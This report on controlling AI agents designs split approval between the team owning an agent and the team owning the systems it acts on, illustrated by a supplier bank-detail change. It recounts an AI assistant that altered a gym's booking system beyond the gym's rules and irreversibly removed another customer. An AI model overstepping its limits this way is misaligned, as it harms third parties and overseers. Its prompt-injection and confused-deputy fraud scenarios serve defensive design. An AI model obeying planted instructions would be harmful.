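# Splitting approval between the team that owns an AI agent and the team that owns the systems it acts on

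## What is being split, and between whom

Split approval is a way to control what an AI agent does to systems that its own team does not run. The team that builds or operates the agent sets the agent's limits, and the team that runs the affected database, service or code approves what the agent does there. This matters because agents now update records and prepare payments as well as answer questions, and in a large organisation another team often owns those records.

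### Agents and tool calls

An agent here means a language-model system that plans and carries out actions through software tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the system acts, and the outcome goes back to the model to plan the next step. A chatbot that only produces an answer has no such loop. Reid and colleagues also caution that "plan" describes a pattern in the output and does not imply human-like understanding.

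The model by itself changes nothing outside the conversation. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns parts of the model's output into actions. One such part is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to use with it, such as "update bank details" with a supplier number and a new account number. The harness sends the call to the database, which carries it out or refuses it, and the harness then passes the result back to the model. Tools can also write to files, control devices or perform transactions, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The tool call is the natural place to put a control because it has definite content that a program or a person can inspect before anything happens.

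In conventional software, a programmer fixes the sequence of database calls in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's user typically states a goal, and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information. Two routes to the same goal can use different resources, and permission for one may not cover the other. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. The people who run the agent therefore cannot list every action beforehand, and the people who run a database cannot tell from the task alone which calls they will receive.

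### The supplier example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company's finance automation team owns an invoice agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares payments. The agent also has a tool that changes entries in the supplier database, which the procurement systems team runs. An accounts clerk asks the agent to replace a supplier's bank details because the supplier has written to say it has changed banks. One of the supplier's invoices is due that week. Once the new account number is in the database, all later payments to the supplier will go to that account.

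The finance automation team is the agent owner, the team that builds or runs the agent and answers for how it behaves. The procurement systems team is the system owner, the team that runs the system the agent acts on. The clerk is the requester, the person or agent whose instruction led to the action. Each knows something the others mostly don't.

The agent owner knows from its tests and logs how the agent fails, including how often it puts a wrong value into a tool call, a fault that IMDA lists among the ordinary risks of agents. Reid and colleagues add that language models fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in wording. An invoice agent also reads documents from outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection, where someone plants text in a document or email so that the model will treat it as an instruction. But a team can know all this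 and still not know whether the supplier really changed banks.

The system owner knows that requests of this kind are a common route for fraud. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Mandate fraud* (2022) describes how someone poses as a genuine supplier, asks for a change to the payment details, and collects the payments that follow. The fraudster may get the supplier's details from intercepted email, corrupt staff or publicly announced contracts. Report Fraud, the British police reporting service, says on its *Mandate fraud* page that criminals often add a fake invoice and an email address very close to the real one. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts losses to business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. That category covers more than bank-detail changes, so the losses involving supplier records are smaller by an unknown amount.

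Organisations were checking changes to suppliers' bank details long before AI agents arrived. NHS Scotland Counter Fraud Services' *Bank Mandate Fraud* tells staff to ask for the current bank details as well as the new ones, and to contact the supplier through details already on file, never those on the change request. A line manager then examines the paperwork before authorising the change. These checks are needed however good the software is, because an agent that works perfectly will still send the money to a thief if the supplier's letter is forged.

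In the example, the procurement systems team keeps the suppliers' verified contacts and makes the call. Elsewhere, a team other than the one that runs the database may do that job. The National Anti-Fraud Network's *Bank Mandate Fraud Guidance Document*, for instance, recommends that a senior member of the finance team authorise the change.

The clerk knows what prompted the change: the letter, the deadline, perhaps a remark from the supplier's bookkeeper the week before. That context is hard to recover from a database entry. But the forger may have deceived the clerk, who probably never sees the tool call the agent produces from the request.

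### Scope, grant and approval

Three kinds of permission bear on the clerk's request, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

The team that owns the agent sets its scope, which is the outer limit on what the agent may do anywhere. The finance automation team might allow the invoice agent to read invoices, prepare payments for a person to release, and change existing suppliers' records. It might forbid the agent to create suppliers or release payments.

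A grant is permission from the team that owns a system for an agent to perform certain operations on that system. For example, the procurement systems team might let the invoice agent read supplier records and edit the contact and bank fields, but not delete anything.

An approval is a decision by a named person or role to let one particular action go ahead: this supplier, this old account number, this new one. Where the same harmless change comes up again and again, the system owner can issue a standing approval, which covers a defined class of actions in advance, with limits and an end date. Corrections to suppliers' telephone numbers, up to twenty a day for the next six months, would be a candidate. (The telephone number is less harmless than it looks if staff later use it to verify a change of bank.)

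The invoice agent needs both scope and grant, and an approval where the company requires one, before it may access the bank field. Having the update tool in its list shows only that the agent can technically make the call. Zhou and Zhang distinguish tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. The section on access rules covers how software combines the rules on scope, grant and approval.

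These terms have different meanings in the literature. Zhou and Zhang's "grant" is the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent for a task, and their "approval" may enlarge that grant. In this report, a grant always comes from the system's side, and an approval covers a single action without changing the grant. IMDA's "action-space", the range of actions open to an agent given its tools and permissions, is closest to what this report calls scope.

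### Delegation chains and the confused deputy

A delegation chain is the path from a person through one or more agents to an action. In the example, the chain is short, running from the clerk through the invoice agent to the database. It grows when agents pass work to each other. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes a payer who asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper agent then asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The bookkeeper agent needs evidence that the request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent needs evidence that it came from an authorised bookkeeper.

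The article argues that such evidence is often missing. The logs may record that one service called another without showing that anybody authorised the delegation. The article's author is developing a protocol to fill this gap and so has a reason to stress it, but the hazard existed long before agents.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic statement of the problem. Hardy tells a story, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run the company's compiler, which collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating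 system let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer, who had no right to touch that file, got the compiler to use its own right for him. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the licence from the system's staff and the rights of whoever ran it. The compiler had no way to indicate which of the two it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it.

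The same thing can happen in the supplier example if the company also runs a mail agent, which sorts the accounts inbox and hands tasks to other agents but has no grant on the supplier database. Suppose the company requires no approval for bank-detail changes. A fraudster, posing as the supplier, emails new bank details and asks for an update before the next payment run. The mail agent passes the request to the invoice agent as a task. The invoice agent makes the tool call under its own credentials, and the database accepts it.

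The change is within the invoice agent's scope, and the grant permits it. Both checks pass because they cover only the agent making the call, and the problem is the stranger whose email started the chain. The clerk never saw that email. Afterwards, the database log shows a legitimate agent performing a permitted operation.

Reid and colleagues say that agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They recommend narrowing the permissions at each step of delegation and checking again, at every privileged action, that the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose authority it acts) has authorised the request. For a bank-detail change, an approver would catch the fraud by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, but not by only confirming that the request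 came from the company's own invoice agent.

### Three moments of decision

An organisation makes decisions about an agent at three separate times. It decides whether to admit the agent, meaning let it operate in the organisation, and records admitted agents in a list called the agent registry. It also decides whether to give the agent access to a particular system and whether to approve a single action. The agent owner and the system owner can divide the work of each decision.

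| Moment | Question in the supplier example | Agent owner's part | System owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | May the invoice agent operate in the company? | Proposes the scope, presents test results, names who answers for the agent | Names operations on the supplier database that it would refuse to any agent |
| Grant | What may the agent do in the supplier database? | Asks for the access that the work needs and discloses known failures | Decides on the operations, the conditions and the end date |
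| Approval | May this supplier's account number change to this one? | Blocks the call if it exceeds the scope or the agent is malfunctioning | Verifies the change with the supplier, then allows or refuses it |

Problems arise when people rely on an earlier decision at a moment that needs a new one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical scenario close to the supplier example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.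 The scenario doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is the same as in Hardy's case. His compiler was also sound when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous when the staff later added the licence without checking that access against every way in which the compiler wrote files.

A grant cannot replace approvals either, at least for actions with serious consequences. IMDA describes one arrangement in which a person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and a looser one in which approval is required only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. Both specify when a person decides, but not whether that person works for the agent owner or the system owner.

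Even an approval for a single action can go out of date before the action happens. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws the approval. In the supplier example, suppose the procurement systems team approves the new account number on Monday, but the real supplier calls on Tuesday to say that it never changed banks. A tool call still waiting for Tuesday night's update should not go through based on Monday's approval.

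## Deciding which team sets the limits and which approves the action

In the supplier example, the finance automation team sets the invoice agent's limits and the procurement systems team approves the new account number. The company could instead have let the clerk confirm the change, left everything to the finance automation team, or given a central security team all decisions about agents. Each of these is simpler to run than a split, so anyone who proposes a split has to explain what benefit justifies the extra work.

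### The argument for the split

The team that runs a system usually knows best what a change to it will do. The procurement systems team may know, for example, that refunds also go to the account in the bank field and that the payment run reads that field on Tuesday nights. NHI Management Group's *Who should approve just-in-time access requests for agents?*, an article for security practitioners, recommends sending requests to use a tool to its owner and requests for data to the data's steward, rather than by default to whoever operates the agent. It also warns that this fails when generic on-call staff approve requests for sensitive data, or when nobody is sure who owns the tool or data. The case for approval by the system's team is therefore much weaker if that team only keeps the servers running and doesn't understand what the system contains.

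The team that owns an agent knows more about it than the teams that own the systems it acts on. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. That owner can notice problems that no single system's team can. Suppose a model update makes the invoice agent swap digits in long numbers. The procurement systems team sees an occasional bad account number, the tax team sees an occasional bad reference, and neither has much cause for alarm. The finance automation team, which owns the agent, has the logs from both systems and can tell that the agent has changed.

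The teams also have different things to gain and lose. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts a case in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user stood to gain a place in a class, while the gym and the other customer bore the damage. That was a customer and a business, not two teams in one company, but a company can create the same incentives. If management judges the finance automation team by how many invoices go through without human help, each phone call to a supplier counts against it. The procurement systems team has to explain to an unpaid supplier where the money went. (In some companies the loss comes out of the finance budget, and there this part of the argument carries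 less weight.)

The argument so far supports giving each decision to the better-placed team. An action should still need consent from both teams, because even a well-placed, well-motivated team makes mistakes.

Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper that lists "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. A mechanism that needs two keys to unlock is more robust than one that needs only one. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, a set of course slides. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this mattered for computers, and they give the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Once the keys are separated, different programs, organisations or individuals can be responsible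 for them, and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. The supplier database faces all three dangers because the agent may type a wrong digit, a stranger may forge a letter, and an employee may be in on the fraud.

Accountants had a related practice, separation of duty. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought it into computer security in a 1987 paper. They argued that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error in their records, whereas military security concentrates on secrecy. They proposed dividing a transaction among different people, so that one person orders goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. A false record then gets through only if several people collude or all make mistakes. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's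 *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Separation of privilege means that access requires two conditions to be met. Separation of duty means that no one person may carry out a whole transaction. A company can have one without the other. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites a rule in Amazon's cloud that permission to launch a server does not include permission to attach a role to it, which determines what the server can access. Google Cloud has a similar rule. But if a company gives both permissions to the same engineer, a fraudster still has to deceive only one person.

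According to *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026), a logical separation between parts of a system becomes an enforceable security boundary only if their credentials, privileges and failure domains (the sets of components that fail together) are also separate. For example, if the finance automation team holds an administrator's password to the supplier database, it can change the database without procurement's approval.

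A split needs one decision from each side, not just a minimum number of approvers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out a formal scheme for delegating authority to agents, includes group delegation, which is valid only if several principals authorise it. If a company required approval from any two of five named people, both could come from the finance automation team, with the same knowledge and targets.

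### Leaving it to the requester or the agent owner

Approval by the requester is quick because that person is already at the screen, knows what they meant, and feels any delay. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works largely this way. According to IMDA, it reads files freely but by default needs the user's approval before it edits a file, runs a command or makes a network request. This suits developers working on their own prototypes, because they own what the agent changes.

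It also suits changes that are easy to undo. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT ticket on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated about 60 percent of tickets as low in severity and fully reversible. For these, its ticketing agent needs only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30 percent, and the agent doesn't handle the rest. The low-risk group includes access requests, which may not belong there, because revoking access doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime.

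An agent with broad permissions can carry out requests that the requester has no right to make. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of an update agent that can write to every part of a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Asking the insider to confirm the deletion would not have prevented it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. Applying this rule would have saved the logs if the software had checked the insider's own rights before the deletion.

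An honest requester can be fooled, as the clerk was by the forged letter. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may be used in a decision from a source with the authority to make it. The letter and the clerk's belief in it are both information, so neither is enough to authorize the action.

Many designs are also technically weak because they show the confirmation request inside the agent's own interface, where a compromised agent might alter the question or supply the answer. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), a design for managing what company agents can know and do, surveys the published security architectures of four large agent platforms. None of them enforced sending approvals through a channel that the agent could neither read nor write to.

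If the agent owner approves everything instead, the decisions go to people who understand the agent and can repair it. This works well while the agent acts only on its own team's systems or on a test copy. Some companies may adopt this arrangement unintentionally. IMDA's example of how to divide responsibilities within an organisation covers senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but has no separate role for the team whose system the agent changes. Without that role, the team that built the agent is likely to make the decisions.

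The weakness grows as the agent acts on more systems. The finance automation team would have to judge actions on supplier accounts and later on tax records, and it would know less about the consequences with each new system. It would also be approving its own product's output.

### One control owner for the whole path

Practitioners disagree about whether to divide these decisions at all. In one article, NHI Management Group argues for a single control owner with authority over the full access path, including identities, approval rules, logs and revocation. The group warns that when several teams each own one credential or one platform, they accumulate policy exceptions that none of them can undo quickly, and nobody can cut off a misbehaving agent everywhere at once. In companies with shared services, it suggests giving the role to platform security or identity engineering. It advises against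 giving the role to whoever manages the model.

A central owner can also spot combinations of steps that separate owners miss. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent with permission to read quarterly revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service that draws charts. Each team may find its own step acceptable, but the revenue figures have left the company. Splitting approval between an agent owner and one system owner does little to prevent this, because neither monitors every step.

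Larger organisations already centralise parts of the job. IMDA recommends that they use one system to issue and track all agent identities and their permissions. The drug company MSD, another of its case studies, sends agents with the most autonomy to an enterprise-wide architecture review where appropriate. MSD is also building a layer at its AI gateway to enforce policy while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that layer is in place.

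A central team, however, cannot tell from a policy whether a supplier has changed banks. It must either ask procurement, which makes procurement the real approver, or decide without knowing. One error or stolen account in the central team can also expose every system. Central control suits decisions that should be the same across the company, such as which agents to admit and what every log must contain, but it is poorly suited to judgements about particular suppliers.

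NHI Management Group also makes the opposite case. Its article *Who should approve creation and permission grants for a new agent identity?* recommends splitting decisions by type. The agent's own team and identity governance (the people who control how accounts are issued and withdrawn) decide whether the agent should have an identity at all. The owner of each protected resource then approves each permission. The article argues that when one approver controls the whole flow, teams usually miss the gradual expansion of an agent's privileges. It cites the group's own figure that 97 percent of non-human identities, which include ordinary service accounts, have excessive privileges. The figure suggests that over-permission is common, but it doesn't show that a second approver would fix it, and neither article compares incidents under the two arrangements.

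The conflict is smaller than it looks, because even the article in favour of one control owner accepts that companies can distribute approval as long as they do not distribute accountability. The *Reference Architecture* divides the work similarly. A shared layer establishes who is making a request and with what delegated authority, while the components that own protected resources continue to enforce the controls suited to those resources. A company can therefore let a central team own the systems for identities, rules, logs and emergency stops, and leave judgements about a supplier's bank account to procurement.

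Who prevails when the teams disagree is still in dispute. Under a single control owner, the central team could order the procurement systems team to accept the invoice agent, whereas under a split it could only take the matter to a manager above both. Procurement should probably keep its veto on bank details, because only it has the evidence, but the central team should prevail on matters such as a log format.

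### Where the split goes wrong

Splitting approval between the two teams is worthwhile when an agent changes another team's system, the change is hard to undo, and that team can check something the agent's team can't. It wastes time when the agent is only doing something like reading a price list.

Even where split approval is suitable, each approver may assume that the other has checked properly. IMDA warns that involving many parties in an agent's lifecycle can diffuse accountability, and that people tend to over-trust a system that has performed well. Suppose, for illustration, that finance automation and procurement would each miss one bad change in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If procurement trusts finance automation and catches only half of what it lets through, one bad change in twenty gets past both (0.1 × 0.5). If procurement always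 follows finance automation's lead, one in ten gets through, and the second approval only adds delay.

Asking finance automation about the agent and procurement about the supplier avoids this. Finance automation can give most of its answer in advance by setting the agent's scope and having software check each call the agent makes, so two people don't have to approve every change. The person in procurement who rings the supplier should also know that nobody else will ring them.

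A second approver can also hold up good changes. If each team independently refuses one legitimate change in twenty, the company loses almost one in ten legitimate changes (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). The procurement systems team has little reason to mind, since finance pays the late fee and handles the complaint. NHI Management Group acknowledges that separating approvals adds friction but gives no figures. The section on the number of approvals covers what researchers have measured.

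Several rules discourage procurement from blocking requests without good reason. Procurement gives a reason for each refusal. A request that it hasn't answered by an agreed time goes to a manager responsible for both teams. The request is not approved by default, and IMDA likewise recommends refusing an action when the human supervisors are unreachable. The company also counts delays in procurement's performance figures, alongside the frauds it stopped. For routine changes, procurement can issue standing approvals so that it doesn't have to review each request. A system owner who dislikes agents can still delay approval under these rules, and then senior management has to decide whether it wants the agent in that database.

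In a small firm, the same two people may run both the agent and the supplier database, so there is no second team to ask. They can still separate their duties for each transaction. Nash and Poland describe a real commercial example of this arrangement, called dynamic separation of duty, in which a person's right to take one step depends on who took the others. In the small firm, either person may handle a request to change a supplier's bank details, and either may ring the supplier to confirm it, but nobody does both for the same change. A firm with only one suitable person might ask its outside bookkeeper to make the call. Or it can leave bank details out of the agent's scope and type them in by hand, which takes little work if there are only a few changes a year.

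### Two to allow, one to stop

If an action needs consent from both teams, either can block it by withholding consent. In practice, it is harder to ensure that each team can withdraw consent quickly, at any hour, without the other's help.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults helps to explain why stopping should be this easy. They recommend starting from no access and stating the conditions for permission, an idea they trace to E. Glaser in 1965. A mistake in a mechanism that gives explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people soon notice, while a mistake in one that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Much the same is true of teams. If procurement wrongly blocks the invoice agent, the clerk complains within hours. If it wrongly lets a change through, the first complaint may come weeks later from a supplier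 who hasn't been paid.

Other designs have the same asymmetry. In the responsibility matrix of *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a new policy needs two signatures before it goes into production, but any of three roles, including the chief information security officer, can trigger the emergency stop. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also proposes automatic circuit breakers. When monitoring flags suspicious behaviour, the software immediately invalidates the agent's active tokens (the temporary credentials it uses) along the whole delegation chain.

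The agent owner and the system owner need different ways to stop the agent. The finance automation team suspends the agent, which stops its work everywhere. The procurement systems team blocks it only at the supplier database, because that team can't judge the agent's other work. The block has to work even when the finance automation team is asleep or an attacker has taken over both the agent and that team's controls, so it should run on procurement's own credentials.

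Stopping the agent halfway through a batch can leave some records changed and others not, and the supplier's invoice is still due that week. Each team should work out beforehand how to finish or reverse a half-done batch and how staff will pay urgent invoices by hand. Otherwise people will hesitate to stop the agent. A stop can also become a permanent veto without anyone having to justify it, so a manager over both teams should review it within, say, one working day. The agent stays stopped during the review, and both teams must consent again before it restarts.

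### The decisions in the supplier example

The table applies this to the invoice agent. Identity governance appears in it as the central team that runs the machinery.

| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the invoice agent | Finance automation and identity governance together | Procurement systems, cybersecurity | Either of the two deciding teams |
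| Set its scope | Finance automation | Procurement systems, accounts staff | Identity governance, if the scope exceeds the terms of admission |
| Grant access to the supplier database | Procurement systems | Finance automation, on the agent's known failures | Finance automation, by keeping an operation out of scope |
| Approve a new account number | Procurement systems, after ringing the supplier | The clerk, on what prompted the request | Finance automation, or the clerk by withdrawing the request |
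| Widen the scope, for example to create suppliers | Finance automation, with identity governance | Procurement systems | Identity governance everywhere; procurement systems in its own database, by refusing a new grant |
| Suspend the agent everywhere | Finance automation or identity governance, acting alone | Nobody beforehand; procurement and accounts hear at once | Nobody; a manager reviews it afterwards |
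| Block the agent at the supplier database | Procurement systems, acting alone | Nobody beforehand; finance automation hears at once | Nobody; a manager reviews it afterwards |

The row on widening the scope is the easiest to get wrong, because the change can look like an update to an agent that has already been accepted. Suppose the finance automation team decides that the agent should create new suppliers as well as edit existing ones. Procurement's existing grant does not cover creating suppliers, so procurement has to make a new decision. It may well refuse, because an agent that can both create a supplier and prepare a payment to it combines two jobs that Clark and Wilson would have given to different people.

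## Writing the split into access rules

The finance automation team can decide that the invoice agent must not export the supplier list, and the procurement systems team can decide to check every new account number first. Neither decision stops a tool call by itself. Software between the agent and the database has to examine each call and refuse the ones that break a rule, and it needs both teams' rules in a form it can apply.

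### The rule and five operations

Call the agent's scope S, the operations that the requester may carry out in person R, and the operations that the system's grant opens to the agent G. Procurement marks some of the operations in G as needing an approval. The database should carry out an operation only if

operation ∈ S ∩ R ∩ G, and a valid approval exists wherever the grant demands one.

The sign ∩ means what the sets have in common, so an operation missing from any of them is not allowed. An approval does not add operations to the sets. If the agent tries to delete a supplier and somebody in procurement clicks "approve", the database should still refuse, because the grant never included deletion.

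In the supplier example, the agent's scope covers reading records, changing addresses and changing bank details. The clerk may do all three and also export the whole list. Procurement's grant lets the agent read records and change addresses freely, but change bank details only with approval.

| Operation | In the agent's scope? | Within the clerk's rights? | In the system's grant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
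| Read a supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Export all suppliers | No | Yes | No | Refused by scope and by grant |
| Change an address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes, with approval | Refused until procurement approves this change |
| Delete a supplier | No | No | No | Refused by all three |

The clerk can still export the list by hand. Two rules block the agent from doing it, so if finance automation accidentally widens the agent's scope, procurement's grant still blocks the export.

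The clerk's rights never decide a result in this table, so they are easy to leave out of a design, but the requester's rights matter when somebody else is asking. If an auditor who may only read supplier records asks the invoice agent to change an address, scope and grant both permit it, and only the auditor's own rights block it. The same check stops the fraudster whose email reached the invoice agent through the mail agent, since a stranger has no rights in the database, provided the software can tell that the request began with a stranger. The forged letter gets past all three sets because the clerk is a real employee who may change bank details, which leaves procurement's phone call as the only defence.

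The result also depends on how the database divides up its operations. An agent that may read any record can read all of them in a loop and produce the export that the rules forbid, so procurement needs a cap, say fifty records per task. If the database treats the address and the account number as two fields of a single "update" operation, no rule can allow a change to one and hold back a change to the other. Procurement can avoid this by giving the agent a separate tool for each field and no general update tool. Zhou and Zhang similarly say that the precision of systems that confine an agent's requests and processes depends on how the restrictions map onto the requests and objects those systems control.

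### Two AWS accounts, or one

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) already enforces part of this formula. An AWS account holds identities and resources under one administration. An identity-based policy attaches to a user or role (an identity that a person or program can take on) and lists what that user or role may do. A resource-based policy attaches to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may do what to it. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, when a role in one account requests access to a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request once in each account and allows it only if both evaluations return "Allow".

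The documentation gives the example of Carlos, a developer whose role sits in one account and who wants to save a file in another. His role's policy allows all operations on the objects in a production bucket and denies everything on any bucket with "log" in its name. He tries the log bucket first by mistake, and the policy in his own account blocks him. He then tries the production bucket, where the policies in both accounts allow the request, and AWS saves the file. If he tried to delete an object there, AWS would refuse solely because of the second account's policy. His own policy allows deletion, but the bucket's policy allows only reading, writing, replicating and restoring objects.

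If the invoice agent's role is in finance automation's account and the supplier data is in procurement's, neither team can give the agent access to the data without the other. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that when both are in the same account, an allow in either the role's policy or the data's policy is enough, unless one of them explicitly denies access.

Suppose finance automation's policy lets the agent read records, change addresses and change bank details, while procurement's policy on the data lets it only read. The agent is limited to reading if the two teams use separate accounts, but if they share one it can do all three, even though procurement's policy still lists only reading. The agent can then make changes that procurement hasn't approved. Two teams in the same department may well share an account because of cost or history, so it is worth checking first whether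 they do.

Separate accounts are the cleanest remedy. If the teams must share one, procurement can explicitly deny bank-detail changes in the resource's policy, since an explicit denial overrides any allow. This helps only if finance automation's administrators cannot edit that policy. A permissions boundary can also cap what a user or role may do, because the identity's own policies can then grant only actions that the boundary also allows. AWS warns that removing the boundary may widen the identity's access, so the central identity team should hold the right to remove it. That team can also set limits for the whole organisation, through service control policies on identities and resource control policies on resources. If the resource has no policy of its own, these limits and the user's policy must all allow the action.

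Even across accounts, one team can make most of the decision. The team that owns the resource can create a role in its own account and let outsiders assume it, and the role's policy then defines what they can reach. Procurement would lose no control by doing this. Finance automation's AWS policy would still control whether the invoice agent may assume procurement's role, but finance automation would have to enforce any narrower scope in the harness.

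The AWS check covers S and G. If the agent uses one role for everybody, the check does not cover the clerk's rights, because AWS can then identify only the role. Two allows also do not amount to approval of a specific account number. The company has to build the checks on the clerk's rights and the account number elsewhere.

Other platforms have similar rules. Google Cloud's principal access boundary policies limit the resources that an identity is eligible to access, and the identity still needs a separate permission on the resource. In the Gateway interface of Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, a team can write a route that sends traffic to a service in another team's namespace (a separate area of the same cluster). The route works only if a ReferenceGrant in the other namespace allows it. The ReferenceGrant controls only the reference between the two namespaces,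 not the traffic sent over it, so it could not allow a change of address while blocking a change of bank details.

### Adding the requester's rights

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys and controls which people and software may use them. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes an authorisation ceiling, a list of policies attached to each registered agent. When an agent acts for a person, Vault checks the request separately against the person's ordinary policies and the agent's ceiling, and allows it only if both permit it. The ceiling can never add access, so an auditor with read-only access still can't make changes through the invoice agent, even if the agent's ceiling permits them.

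By default, Vault also adds a narrow policy that lets the agent read its own registry record. The default policies prevent an agent from raising its own ceiling. Without them, an agent asked to tidy up some settings for an administrator could raise its ceiling if the administrator's rights include editing it. An operator who switches these policies off must make sure that the remaining ceiling policies don't allow this.

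The ceiling applies only when the agent acts for somebody else. Suppose the invoice agent also matches invoices every night with no clerk involved. Vault then applies the agent's baseline policies without the ceiling, so a team that tests the agent only through clerks' requests will miss whatever else those policies allow. In a Red Hat demonstration, by contrast, the policy engine refuses any request that has no user behind it. This closes the gap but rules out the nightly run unless the company running the agent names a person on whose authority it acts. A workable compromise is to give the nightly job its own identity, with permission only to read supplier records, and to treat that identity's permissions as R.

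Red Hat's demonstration shows how much access a user can lose when an agent is limited to the permissions it shares with that user. A user called Bob has access to finance and admin documents, and a summarising agent has access to finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, only the finance permission remains. He can open three of the five documents on his own, including a public one, but only two through the agent. The agents in this design carry no credentials and make no access decisions, so the limits do not depend on a model following instructions.

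The access rules also need to specify whose rights the software looks up. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) defines effective permission as the intersection of what the agent, the user and the resource each allow, and describes a test of what happens when the user's permissions are left out. Okta, which sells identity software, set up a server of salary data with three permissions: read your own pay, read everyone's, and change anyone's. It then ran the same requests through an agent set up in two ways. In one, the agent was an ordinary application with its own broad permissions, acting through a token it obtained on the user's behalf. In the other, the agent had its own identity, and the authorisation server evaluated both the agent and the user.

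The first arrangement let an engineer's agent read every salary in the company and then, on a further request, change anyone's pay. It also let a planner with read-only access to all salaries gain permission to change them. The second arrangement refused all three requests. The finance chief, who held every permission, got everything he asked for under both arrangements.

The token carried the engineer's name even in the arrangement that failed. A log would have shown that the agent was acting for him, although the token was issued without regard to his entitlements. So a team that finds the clerk's name in its logs cannot conclude that the clerk's rights were checked.

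Okta co-wrote the protocol behind the arrangement that passed, and sells a product based on it. The test shows that one common shortcut can fail, but not how often companies leave it in that state or that Okta's protocol is the only fix. Vault and the Red Hat demonstration both perform the missing check in other ways.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

When agents pass work to each other, the simplest extension of the formula adds one set for each agent. With n agents between the requester and the system, the allowed operations are R ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ G. Each further agent can only remove operations. In Red Hat's demonstration, Alice and the summarising agent she uses both have access to engineering and finance documents. If that agent passes work to a reviewing agent with access to engineering and admin, the chain has access to engineering only.

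For the supplier database, this rule would stop the fraud that begins in the accounts inbox. The mail agent has no reason to change bank details, so its scope excludes that operation, and no chain that includes the mail agent can perform it. But the rule would also stop some sensible divisions of labour. In the O'Reilly example, a bookkeeper agent asks a banking agent to move money so that the bookkeeper agent doesn't need that power itself. Under a strict intersection, the payment fails. The obvious fix is to give the bookkeeper agent the power to move money, which makes it more dangerous.

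*Overlaying Governance* has a rule that avoids this. It stores permissions as a graph of relations, such as "this user may view this folder" and "this user has delegated to this agent". For a given folder, the people and agents who may view it are

H ∪ (A ∩ D),

where H is the set of people with permission to view it, A is the set of agents with an active session in the folder's scope, and D is the set of agents that can be reached by delegation from somebody in H. People keep the access they had before. An agent gets in only if it is in both A and D. The agents in the middle of the chain need not be in A, so a bookkeeper agent can pass on a request for something it could not do itself.

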